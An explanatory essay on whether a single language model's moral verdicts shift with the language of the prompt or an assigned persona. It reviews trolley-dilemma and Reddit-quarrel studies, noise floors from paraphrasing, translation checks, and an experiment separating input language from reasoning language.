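# Whether a Single Language Model's Moral Verdicts Vary Across Languages and Personas

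## What is being asked when we ask whether a model has one moral view?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, for moral verdicts, and the verdict can depend on the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example. A young man's girlfriend, a recovering addict he has been with for only six months, is pregnant. His rich parents will not help her with money until she takes a paternity test. A model that the paper does not name condemned the parents' ultimatum when the story was in English, but supported them when it was in Chinese, in a standard translation.

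Two verdicts are too few to establish that this model has one morality in English and another in Chinese, though it may. The translation may have altered the story slightly. The two answers may have been almost equally probable to begin with, so that any change of wording would have changed the verdict. Or a Chinese text may lead the model to answer as a different character, much as a request to play a part would. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing roughly how a model arrives at an answer and how researchers ask for one.

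### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same whatever the user writes. The model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. For the paternity case, the weights therefore assign probabilities to a great many possible replies, some harsh on the parents and some not, rather than storing one answer. Those probabilities depend on all the text that came before.

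That preceding text is the prompt. In a chat product it usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator of the service places ahead of the user's message and that the user often never sees. A setting called temperature then governs how the software picks among the candidate tokens. Each candidate *n* has a raw score $z_n$, and its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_n(T) = \frac{e^{z_n/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

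Suppose a model has only two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong", and scores "wrong" half a point higher. It will answer "wrong" about 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, over 99% of the time at 0.1, and always at 0, where the software picks the token with the highest score. If a translation shifts the scores by one point, so that "not wrong" leads by half a point, the share of "wrong" verdicts falls from 62% to 38% at temperature 1 and from 100% to 0% at temperature 0. Researchers tend to test at low temperatures. Li and colleagues used 0, and Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used 0.1 for their main results. A reversal at such a setting is real, and a user at the same setting would get it too, but it may come from quite a small change in the underlying probabilities.

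Many current models write out some reasoning before they give a verdict. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the verdict, and so can the language it is in. The input language, in which the user tells the story, can differ from the reasoning language, in which the model works through it. Li and colleagues varied the two separately. They warn that an instruction about the reasoning language controls only the text that the model writes out, and gives no direct access to the computation that produces the text. Their system prompt for Chinese reasoning also assigned a character along with a language, because it began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese".

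The readiness to take on characters goes back to training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. Its writers held all sorts of moral views, and to continue a speech well a model has to predict what that particular speaker would say. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the character that chat models present to users, links their ability to play different parts to this stage. Post-training comes afterwards. Developers train the model further on selected conversations, on signals derived from people's ratings of its replies and, in some cases, against a written specification of how it should behave. What comes out is the default assistant, the persona that a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it another. (A persona is any character or identity that a model speaks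 as, and one sentence in the prompt is often enough to assign a new one.)

How unified the default assistant is remains an open question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) considers the hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas rather than inheriting it from a single speaker. The assistant's values would then come from whatever those fragments happened to contain. If so, it would not be surprising if English and Chinese prompts drew on conflicting fragments, though the hypothesis alone does not show that they do.

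### How researchers ask for one

The simplest method is a forced choice. The researcher describes a dilemma, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one, and asks the model whether the act is permissible. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses permissibility verdicts, together with questionnaire items, to compare models' answers in six languages. This method makes it easy to change one feature of a dilemma, or only its language, and count how many answers change. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the choice was, and the format leaves no room for "it depends" or a request for more facts. Trolley dilemmas are also quite unlike the problems people bring to a chatbot.

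Li and colleagues asked models to assign blame in everyday conflicts. They used stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel they were part of and other users decide whether the writer was in the wrong. The models were asked for a one-letter answer meaning wrong or reasonable, along with an explanation. The forum's decisions provide a human benchmark, although its commenters are self-selected.

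Verdicts on real quarrels are hard to interpret because each quarrel involves many considerations at once. The paternity case involves money, trust, addiction, an unborn child and the question of who counts as family, and a one-letter judgment does not show which of these decided the verdict. The model's explanation may help, but it is also generated text and may not accurately describe what produced the letter. Li and colleagues also discarded replies with no usable judgment, including refusals, which left as few as 762 verdicts on 847 Reddit stories in some conditions. If a model declines to judge in one language but judges freely in another, the remaining verdicts will not show that difference.

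Researchers can also leave cases aside and give the model a questionnaire, usually one that comes out of moral foundations theory. According to this theory, people everywhere share a few innate kinds of moral concern, and each culture builds its own morality on top of them. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, an examination of Dutch translations of the theory's two main instruments, sets out the usual five:

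- care, the concern to prevent harm;
- fairness, which covers cheating, unequal treatment, justice and rights;
- loyalty to the groups one belongs to, including a readiness for self-sacrifice;
- authority, or respect for tradition, hierarchy and the social order;
- purity (also known as sanctity), the avoidance of physical and spiritual contamination, which the theory connects with disgust.

A later version of the questionnaire divides fairness into equality and proportionality, and Li and colleagues use that longer list.

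The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, each rated from 0 to 5. Two further items are used only to detect inattentive respondents. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong. In the second half, they rate how much they agree with statements. One loyalty statement, paraphrased, is that people should stand by their relatives even after those relatives have behaved badly. Each foundation's score is the sum of its six ratings, from 0 to 30.

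Costa and colleagues asked the models one question at a time so that the order of the items could not affect the answers. They also told the models to give the number before their reasoning, and reasoning written after a number cannot have influenced it. Without an assigned persona, the 15 models averaged about 25 for care and 26 for fairness when their ratings are converted to the 30-point scale, on which Graham and colleagues report about 20 for each among politically moderate Americans. On the other three foundations, the models scored roughly a point below those Americans.

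A questionnaire is good for this kind of comparison because it yields graded scores on questions that large numbers of people have also answered. But it only measures endorsement of general principles. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* criticizes the second half on these grounds, since it consists of general statements even though the developers meant it to measure judgment in context. The gap between principle and verdict can be wide. In Costa and colleagues' results, GPT-4o Mini averaged the maximum of 5 on the care items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2, but it would be rash to infer that Claude Sonnet 4.5 excuses cruelty. The loyalty item is no better as a guide to the paternity case, because both the parents and the pregnant woman whose child may well be their grandchild can appeal to family loyalty.

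### Output, standard and judge

When some of a model's verdicts differ between English and Chinese, saying that its "values" differ conflates questions about the output, the standard behind it, and the judge.

To measure whether the output varies, a researcher changes the condition (the language, the culture named or the persona), keeps the case the same, and counts how many verdicts change. That count has to be compared with a noise floor, which is the variation that appears when the researcher only repeats or rewords the prompt. At temperature 0 a repeat should return the same answer, so rewording is the more informative check. The case also has to stay the same in translation. One of the Chinese versions in Li and colleagues' set replaces YouTube clips with videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform. The substitution is sensible and probably makes no moral difference, but it means the two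 texts differ in more than language.

A standard determines how the features of a case lead to a verdict. It sets how much each consideration counts and how serious a fault must be before the verdict is "wrong". Outputs can vary while the standard stays fixed. Someone who believes that guests should follow the custom of the house will take their shoes off in one home and leave them on in another without having changed their mind. Verdicts can also match when the standards differ. Two people may both condemn the parents' ultimatum, one because it insults the woman and the other because a child will need the money, and then disagree about the next case. So matching verdicts in two languages are not enough to establish that a model applies one standard in both.

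Li and colleagues label the paternity example as a change of standard, with equality as the priority in English and loyalty in Chinese, but it is hard to be sure from this one case. A model that gave every consideration the same weight in both languages, but required a more serious fault before assigning blame in Chinese, would also not have blamed the parents in Chinese. Telling these two explanations apart takes hundreds of cases and some statistics. It is also not obvious that the model can be defended by analogy with the shoe example, because translating the story into Chinese does not change where the young man and his parents live.

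Whether a model has one moral view also depends on what we count as the judge, meaning whatever the verdicts belong to. An actor who defends a murder on stage while playing the murderer has not changed his own opinion of murder. When a language model plays a persona, it is much less clear what holds the opinions. The weights are the same in every language and under every persona, which is a reason to say that there is one judge throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* allows a persona to behave differently in different situations, as someone writes formally at work and casually to friends, but requires its values to be consistent. That requirement can support the opposite conclusion, because a model whose moral standard really did change with the language would be speaking as two personas, even if nobody had asked it to play either.

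Whether a model has one moral view depends heavily on how we define "one moral view." Li and colleagues point to research in which bilingual people judged moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language. Such findings are usually taken as evidence that a person's judgment is less steady than we thought, not as evidence that a bilingual speaker is two people. Whether we should interpret a language model's varying verdicts the same way depends on what makes a bilingual speaker one person (a body, a memory, a life in which the two verdicts may have to be reconciled) and on how much of that a model has.

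Some philosophers hold that the reactions of an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who is fully informed and impartial, determine or reveal what is right. An AI system with wide knowledge and no stake in a dispute can seem to fit this description, but anyone who wants to use one this way has to be able to say which of its verdicts is the observer's. If the English and Chinese answers to the paternity case come from one standard that is sensitive to some relevant difference, both might be correct. If the standards themselves conflict, the user needs a reason other than the model's own assurance to trust one answer over the other.

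## Does changing only the language change the verdict?

Since 2024, several research groups have put the same moral cases to one model in different languages, and all of them found that some answers changed. But it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the language, because a model's verdict can also change when someone rewords the question in English or replaces "Case 1" with "(A)". Few of these studies measured the two effects in a way that lets us compare them.

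### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The largest test builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Participants chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The experiment collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned these dilemmas into a text dataset called MultiTP. They wrote 460 short scenarios in English, each with two options such as "a boy" and "an elderly man", and used Google Translate to translate them into over 100 other languages. Each scenario appears twice in each language, once for each order of the options, for a total of 98,440. Because chat models often refuse to choose who dies, they supplied the start of the answer ("it should save...") and let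 the model finish the sentence. They ran 19 models at temperature 0, including GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and several sizes of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

The scenarios vary six features of those at risk. Jin and colleagues recorded how often the model spared humans over pets, women over men, the fit over the less fit, people of high status over people of low status, the young over the old, and the larger group over the smaller. Each model therefore has six scores between 0 and 1 in each language.

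An age score of 0.5 would mean that the model spared the young exactly as often as the old. To see how far a model's scores spread across languages, Jin and colleagues took the standard deviation around the model's own average. If $\mathbf{s}_1$ to $\mathbf{s}_{107}$ are the sets of six scores in the 107 languages and $\mathbf{m}$ is their average, the spread is

$$\text{spread}=\sqrt{\frac{(\mathbf{s}_1-\mathbf{m})^2+(\mathbf{s}_2-\mathbf{m})^2+\dots+(\mathbf{s}_{107}-\mathbf{m})^2}{106}}$$

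The spread ranged from 14.7 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B, with GPT-4 at 15.8. These figures have no stated unit but are presumably percentage points, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much. It is also unclear whether the formula sums the squared differences across all six features or averages them. For GPT-4, a typical feature varied by about 6.5 points if the formula sums them, or 15.8 points if it averages them. Summing fits the notation better, and it implies a much smaller effect of language.

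A single figure for spread also doesn't show which preferences changed. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four clusters by Llama 3.1 70B's scores. In three clusters, the model always spared humans over pets. In the fourth, which has 24 languages including Georgian, Tamil and Dutch, it gave animals more weight. In Hungarian, Kazakh, Thai and 14 other languages, it spared fit people about half the time, so it had no preference on fitness.

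These clusters show no obvious cultural or linguistic pattern. Dutch is in a cluster with Tamil and Yoruba instead of with German. English and Chinese share a cluster for Llama 3.1 70B, but not for GPT-3 or GPT-4. The sorting method, K-means, divides any data into as many clusters as the researcher requests, so the clusters alone don't establish that the model has four distinct moral outlooks.

Jin and colleagues also measured how far each model was from the human answers, using the straight-line distance between the model's six scores ($a_1$ to $a_6$) and the human ones ($h_1$ to $h_6$):

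$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{(a_1-h_1)^2+(a_2-h_2)^2+\dots+(a_6-h_6)^2}$$

A distance of zero would be a perfect match, and the largest possible distance is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. The average distance across languages, weighted by number of speakers, ranged from 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.45 for GPT-4o Mini. Even the closest model was off by more than 20 percentage points on a typical feature. Its distance also varied by language: 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

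GPT-4o Mini did badly mainly because its preferences were close to all-or-nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, describes larger models in similar terms, as having exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences where human answers are more graded. But the human scores pool the answers of a great many people. If 80% of them spare the young, each of those people may do so every time. A model that always spares the young then scores 1 and counts as 20 points away from humanity, although it may be no more rigid than the individuals in the sample. So the distance partly reflects the difference between one judge and a crowd. (Whether a model's answers in a language resemble those of the people who speak it is a separate matter, for a later section.)

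### Smaller studies and newer models

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, also used the Moral Machine, putting 6,500 scenarios to five models (Falcon, Gemini, Llama, GPT and MPT) in ten languages. They too found that each model's preferences differed between languages. But their comparison with humans conflicts with that of Jin and colleagues. They single out Llama 3 as especially far from human preferences and report that models preferred to save fewer people over more. In MultiTP, the two Llama 3 models were among the three closest to the human answers. The two teams may have used different versions of Llama 3, and they worded their prompts differently, but it is worrying that the same kind of dilemma gave such conflicting results for one model family.

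Two other studies from 2024, by overlapping teams at Microsoft, used fewer but more detailed cases. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B Chat four dilemmas in seven languages. In one of them, a man called Rajesh wants to rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood and could do so by hiding that he eats meat at home. The researchers asked each question 30 times, shuffling the order of the answers. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 30 times in English and the opposite answer in most of the other languages.

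Some of those reversals were more consistent across runs than others. GPT-4 was also unanimous in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, but in Swahili it gave its majority answer in only 17 of the 30 runs. Its answers were divided in only three of the six other languages, so at least one of the reversals must have been unanimous. The order of the options cannot explain a unanimous reversal, but one dilemma cannot show how common such reversals are.

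Agarwal and colleagues then added an explicit moral policy to the prompt, such as preferring loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality, and told the model to apply it strictly. GPT-4 reached the right resolution 93% of the time in English but only 63% of the time in Hindi. The policies came in opposed pairs, so a model that ignored them and always gave the same answer would get about half right. GPT-4 evidently had trouble following the text or the instruction in Hindi. A different verdict in Hindi could therefore reflect poor comprehension rather than a different moral outlook, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open which their results show.

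Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the Defining Issues Test, in which people resolve a dilemma and then rank the considerations that mattered most to them. They gave three models nine dilemmas in up to six languages. Overall, the verdicts in Russian differed most from those in other languages, especially for GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, though ChatGPT's Russian and English verdicts were quite similar. On two dilemmas, the models converged on one answer in every language. They favoured hiring a minority candidate in a prejudiced community and having a rich country share its innovations with a poor neighbour.

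This study also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Llama 2 Chat sometimes replied in English to prompts in Swahili and even in Chinese, so the input language changed while the output language did not. Most models reply in the user's language, so both change together, and separating them requires an experiment like that of Li and colleagues.

Some kinds of moral question don't produce large differences across languages. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and models draw from the same stories in different languages. For nearly all the models, the answers varied less across languages than the human answers did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word for justice in 12 of 14 languages. These results are compatible with verdicts that flip between languages, because a very small change in a model's probabilities can reverse its verdict on a close case without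 changing a general lesson like "justice matters".

The models in most of these studies are old. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) appears to cover the most recent models given a multilingual moral test. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 in six languages. Of its 500 questions, 100 ask for a moral judgment, such as whether one should always tell the truth. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged 4.99 out of 5 on these, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest average, 4.49.

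But those scores measure the quality of the answers, not how often the verdicts flipped. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each answer against a rubric that took the justification into account, so a well-argued "yes" in English and a well-argued "no" in Hindi could both earn full marks. A result from the questions about law is more suggestive. When asked in Chinese, Qwen3 answered as though the user were in China and applied Chinese law. A model may likewise treat the language of a moral question as a clue to where the events take place.

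No published cross-language test of verdicts has come to light for any model released in 2026, or for the current models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the other large developers. *Agentic Large Language Models* still relies on MultiTP for its claim that moral judgments are sensitive to the language of the prompt. In both Microsoft studies, GPT-4 varied less across languages than the weaker models, so newer models may well vary even less.

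### How many verdicts would have changed anyway?

If the verdict changes on 20% of cases between English and Chinese, that flip rate is hard to interpret without the noise floor for the same cases.

That floor can be high. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier Moral Machine test in English and then changed details that have no moral content. They gave four open models 50,000 scenarios each. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the choices of Llama 3.1 70B, 36% of those of Llama 3 8B, and 53% of those of Llama 2 7B. Swapping the two labels, so that "Case 2" came first, changed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices. That model gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt in 12.6% of the scenarios, and the other three each did so in less than 2%. The temperature was 0.6, so repeating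 the same prompt would also have changed some of these answers.

Some of the models tended to choose one label whatever it stood for. With letter labels, Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" when it gave a valid answer. This tendency can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that the earlier study's software had put the option that spared pets under "Case 1" about three times out of four, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets to people. Similarly, if a model leaned towards the first option in English and the second in Hindi, a badly balanced test would make this look like a moral difference.

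MultiTP is fairly well protected against this problem because it has no labels and presents every scenario in both orders. When Jin and colleagues swapped the options, Mistral 7B kept its choice 97% of the time. In Oh and Demberg's test, a version of Mistral 7B changed 78% of its choices when the two scenarios switched order. The difference is probably due to the format. In MultiTP, each option is a few words long and the model names whom to save, while in Oh and Demberg's test the model reads two long paragraphs and answers with a label. A noise floor measured in one test therefore can't be applied to another.

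Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the ability to reason morally in dilemmas. That conclusion seems too strong, because anything, including a label, will easily sway a model that has no strong preference between sparing an athlete and sparing an executive.

 

The pattern of the flips supports this milder reading, because strong preferences seem to survive both relabelling and translation. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent when choosing between more lives and fewer, or between humans and pets. In MultiTP, the same model always spared humans over pets in most languages, and its preference on fitness was the one that vanished in Hungarian and Kazakh.

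An invented example shows what a noise floor does to a result. A researcher gives a model 1,000 cases with two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong". Between English and Chinese, 200 verdicts flip. Between the English text and an English paraphrase, 120 flip. It is tempting to subtract and attribute 80 flips to the language, but this is slightly too low, because a change of wording and a change of language can cancel each other out. Suppose that translating disturbs the wording as much as paraphrasing does, and that the language independently reverses a share *d* of the verdicts. A verdict then flips if exactly one of the two has an effect:

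$$0.20 = 0.12(1-d) + 0.88d$$

This gives a *d* of about 0.105. The language reverses roughly one verdict in ten, where the raw figure suggested one in five.

The number of cases also matters. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 8-point gap between the two flip rates has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 cases and about 10 points with 100. With 100 cases, a gap of that size could appear even if the language had no effect. The four or nine dilemmas in the Microsoft studies are far too few for such an estimate.

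The direction of the flips also matters. If 160 of the 200 go from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 40 go the other way, the share of harsh verdicts falls by 12 percentage points, which is the net shift. Random disturbance should push verdicts about equally in both directions, so a large net shift suggests a systematic effect. A net shift of zero is much less informative, since a language could make the model harsher about some things and more lenient about others.

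MultiTP includes a limited paraphrase test. GPT-4 wrote five new versions of the opening sentence about the brake failure, and Jin and colleagues tried them on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B in 14 languages. Pairs of versions led to the same choice 81% of the time, a flip rate of about 19%. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and by the usual convention that is only moderate agreement.

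We can't subtract this 19% from the spread across languages, because the paraphrase test counts individual verdicts that flip, whereas the spread comes from preference scores, in which opposite flips cancel. If a model spared the young in one half of the cases in English and in the other half in Hindi, its age score would be 0.5 in both languages, even though every verdict had flipped. For a fair comparison, Jin and colleagues would have had to calculate the six scores separately for each paraphrase and report their spread. They also didn't run the paraphrase test on the other 17 models.

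The noise floor also depends on what counts as a paraphrase. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this in English on 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. The models chose from five verdicts, which leaves more room for flips than a yes-or-no question does. Repeating the same prompt changed the verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, produced a flip rate of 7.5%. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, raised the rate to 24.3%.

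A flip rate of 20% between languages would look large next to the 7.5% for small edits but unremarkable next to the 24.3% for retellings. Translation replaces every word and can easily alter the tone, so it is probably more like a retelling than a small edit. A researcher who compares it only with small edits will tend to attribute too many of the flips to language.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that the cases on which a model wavered under repetition were more likely to flip after an edit. This suggests a better way to test languages: write several versions of each case in both languages, and count only the cases where the verdict is steady within each language but differs between them. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this with the Rajesh dilemma, although they shuffled the answers and did not reword the story.

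### Could the translation be at fault?

Even a flip rate well above the noise floor could come from mistakes in the translation. MultiTP describes its less fit characters as a "large" man or woman. In English, "large" is a polite word for overweight, but a translation might use a word that means tall or big. The model would then no longer be choosing between fit and unfit people, and its fitness score would drift towards 0.5 regardless of how it weighs fitness. Llama 3.1 70B scored close to 0.5 on fitness in Hungarian and Kazakh. It is unknown whether mistranslation is the reason, but a native speaker could easily check.

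Jin and colleagues tested their translations by paying crowd workers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much of the English meaning each one preserved. They received 169 responses covering 44 languages. Almost 89% of those languages averaged 3 or more, where 3 means that a substantial amount of the meaning was preserved. Amharic, Polish, Albanian and Latin scored lowest, between 2.0 and 2.5. Many of the averages come from very few raters, though. Polish and Danish each had only one, and Danish got a perfect 5. English scored 4.53 although it needed no translation, which gives some idea of how noisy the ratings are. The remaining 63 languages, including Kazakh, had no raters.

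The researchers also translated the texts back into English and measured how similar the results were to the originals. Back-translation catches gross errors well, but it can miss an ambiguous word. If "large" is translated into Hungarian as "big" and comes back as "large", the result matches the original and the check misses the change.

Comparing widely spoken languages with less widely spoken ones doesn't rule out bad translations as a cause of the differences. Jin and colleagues found almost no relationship between a language's number of speakers and how far the models were from the human answers, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.09 across the 19 models. This would count against bad translations if the translations were worse in less widely spoken languages, as one might expect because translation software tends to be weaker there. But the number of speakers had almost no relationship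 with the translation ratings either (0.08).

The most convincing translation check comes from the Defining Issues Test study, in which Khandelwal and colleagues asked native speakers of all five target languages to read the translated dilemmas. The readers suggested minor style changes to one or two words per dilemma and confirmed that the meaning was intact. A gross mistranslation is therefore unlikely to explain why Russian stood out. Such checks are practical for nine dilemmas, but much less so for 460 scenarios in 107 languages. Khandelwal and colleagues also used Google Translate to turn the models' replies back into English before extracting the verdicts, which could have introduced errors.

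Back-translations could help show whether a verdict changed because of the language or because of the translation. A researcher could translate the Chinese version of a story back into English and ask the model for a new verdict. If the model returns to its original English verdict, the Chinese language probably caused the change. If it repeats its Chinese verdict, the translation probably changed something in the story itself. Jin and colleagues already had these back-translations, but report using them only to measure similarity.

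## What changes with the language, the model's priorities or its severity?

When a model condemns fewer people in Chinese than in English, and the translation is not at fault, its priorities or its severity may have changed. A change in priorities means that it weighs the considerations in a case differently, for instance by giving loyalty more weight than equality. If only its severity has changed, it weighs them as before but requires a more serious fault before condemning anyone. Li and colleagues point out that a developer might be able to correct a change in severity with one adjustment per language, whereas different priorities would probably require retraining. They try to distinguish the two in an experiment with English and Chinese.

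### Varying the two languages separately

Li and colleagues used 847 English stories from the Reddit forum and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas from CMoralEval, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They rewrote the Chinese dilemmas as first-person stories in the style of the forum, then used language models to translate each set into the other language. For each version of a story, they told the model to reason in English or in Chinese. This gives four conditions, written here with the input language first: English/English, English/Chinese, Chinese/English and Chinese/Chinese.

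Li and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025, but only nine in all four conditions. They could not get Gemini 2.5 Flash or o4-mini to reason in Chinese, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick do not write out their reasoning. These four therefore appear only in the matched conditions, English/English and Chinese/Chinese.

Across the 13 models, the share of harsh verdicts was lower in Chinese/Chinese than in English/English, by somewhere between 1.1 and 10.6 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). The mixed conditions make it possible, at least in principle, to divide that difference between the input language and the reasoning language. If $Y(s,t)$ is a model's share of harsh verdicts with input language *s* and reasoning language *t*, the two effects are

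$$\text{input effect}=\frac{|Y(\text{CN},\text{EN})-Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})|+|Y(\text{CN},\text{CN})-Y(\text{EN},\text{CN})|}{2}$$

$$\text{reasoning effect}=\frac{|Y(\text{EN},\text{CN})-Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})|+|Y(\text{CN},\text{CN})-Y(\text{CN},\text{EN})|}{2}$$

Here are some invented shares of harsh verdicts for one model:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English input | 45% | 37% |
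| Chinese input | 42% | 36% |

Changing the input language from English to Chinese lowers the share by 3 points when the reasoning is in English (45 to 42) and by 1 point when it is in Chinese (37 to 36), an average of 2 points. Changing the reasoning language from English to Chinese lowers it by 8 points for English stories and 6 for Chinese ones, an average of 7 points. With only the matched conditions, where the story and the reasoning are in the same language, a researcher would have seen a 9-point fall but couldn't have told how much of it came from each change.

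Both formulas measure how much the language matters, regardless of the direction of the shift. If one model becomes 7 points harsher and another becomes 7 points more lenient, their average effect is 7 points, not zero.

In Li and colleagues' results for the nine models, the reasoning language had on average about twice the effect of the input language. The average effects were 7.16 and 3.46 points on the Reddit stories, and 6.88 and 3.34 points on the Chinese dilemmas. The models differed a great deal. Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, had a reasoning effect of over 20 points on the Reddit stories, while both of Claude Sonnet 4's effects were below 3.

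The reasoning language has a larger effect than the input language in every version of the calculation, but the factor of two is uncertain. Li and colleagues also list each model's share of harsh verdicts in each condition, and applying the formulas to those shares gives different averages. On the Reddit stories, the reasoning effect is 11.3 points and the input effect 7.2; on the Chinese stories, they are 6.2 and 2.0. Some models also ignored the instruction to reason in English when the story was in Chinese. Among the six that followed it more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was about one and a half times the input effect.

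### Why counting flips gives a different answer

The formulas use net shifts, but Li and colleagues also counted flips. By that measure, changing the reasoning language had no more effect on average than changing the input language. Changing only the input language reversed an average of 18.3% of the nine models' Reddit verdicts, while changing only the reasoning language reversed 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 16.1% and 13.1%, respectively. The ratio of reasoning flips to input flips, calculated for each model on each set, ranges from 0.56 to 1.15 and exceeds 1 in only five of 18 cases.

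The two measures disagree because opposite flips cancel in a net shift. Suppose that a model judges 100 cases, and that its verdicts change as follows:

| What changes | Harsh to lenient | Lenient to harsh | Flip rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input language | 10 | 8 | 18% | 2 points |
| Reasoning language | 12 | 5 | 17% | 7 points |

Changing the input language flips one more verdict than changing the reasoning language does. The flips caused by the input language go almost equally in both directions, so the share of harsh verdicts barely changes.

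Li and colleagues matched 13,017 pairs of verdicts that differed only in the reasoning language, with the same model, story and input language. The verdict flipped in 2,518 pairs (19.3%). Chinese reasoning turned 1,710 harsh verdicts into lenient ones and 808 lenient verdicts into harsh ones, a net shift toward lenience of 902 verdicts, or 6.9 percentage points. A split this uneven would almost never occur if each flip were equally likely to go either way. A regression on all the verdicts showed no overall shift toward harshness or lenience with the input language, partly because some models became harsher when the story was in Chinese and others became more lenient.

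A net shift can't be larger than the flip rate that produces it, but Grok 4's published figures break this rule. The tables show its share of harsh verdicts on English Reddit stories rising by 19 points when the reasoning switches to Chinese, but list a flip rate of only 12% for a change of reasoning language. Replies that the researchers discarded might explain some of the gap. An error in one of the tables seems more likely, and is another reason not to rely on the exact averages.

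It is harder to tell how many of the flips are due to language at all. Between English/English and Chinese/Chinese, the flip rate ranged from 16.2% for GLM-4.6 to 36.5% for Ernie, using each model's higher figure from the two sets. Li and colleagues did not measure how often verdicts flip when the language stays the same, and retelling a story in English can flip about as many verdicts as flipped between the two languages for most of these models.

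Results from Nemotron Nano, a small Nvidia model, give some reason to suspect that many flips are noise. On the Reddit stories, it flipped 22.9% of its verdicts when the input language changed, 23.0% when the reasoning language changed, and 22.6% when both did. If the two changes worked independently, changing both should have flipped about 35%. We would expect the same rate each time if Nemotron had a set of close cases that it decided again after any change to the prompt. For Ernie, the effects of the two changes did add up to some extent, with rates of 28.0% for the input language, 32.1% for the reasoning language and 36.5% for both.

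Li and colleagues notice that verdicts on the same stories tend to flip under either change, and estimate that this "shared fragility" accounts for about half of the unstable verdicts on the Reddit stories. They take this as a sign that both the reading of the story and the reasoning about it are fragile. A simpler explanation is that these stories are close cases, but deciding between the two explanations would require running a set of English paraphrases through the same models.

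### Did the priorities hold?

To see what lay behind the verdicts, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's verdicts in each condition. If *P* is the probability of a harsh verdict, the regression is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_7x_7$$

Each *x* is a score from −2 to 2 for how far one moral concern guided the person telling the story. A score of 2 means the concern was their main principle, and −2 means they acted against it. There are seven concerns because the researchers split authority into family authority, which is common in the Reddit stories, and institutional authority, which is common in the Chinese ones. Five language models assigned the scores, and the researchers took the median.

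The intercept $\beta_0$ represents severity, because it sets how likely the model is to condemn someone when none of the seven concerns comes up. The other coefficients are weights that together represent the model's priorities. A negative weight means the model is less likely to condemn people who were guided by that concern.

Ernie is the clearest example. On the Reddit stories, it was much more lenient in Chinese but gave people about the same credit for acting out of care. Its intercept was 0.22 in English/English and −0.94 in Chinese/Chinese, so the probability of a harsh verdict for a story that scores zero on everything fell from 55% to 28%. Its weight for care changed only from −0.76 to −0.80. In both conditions, each extra point for care cut the odds of a harsh verdict by a little over half.

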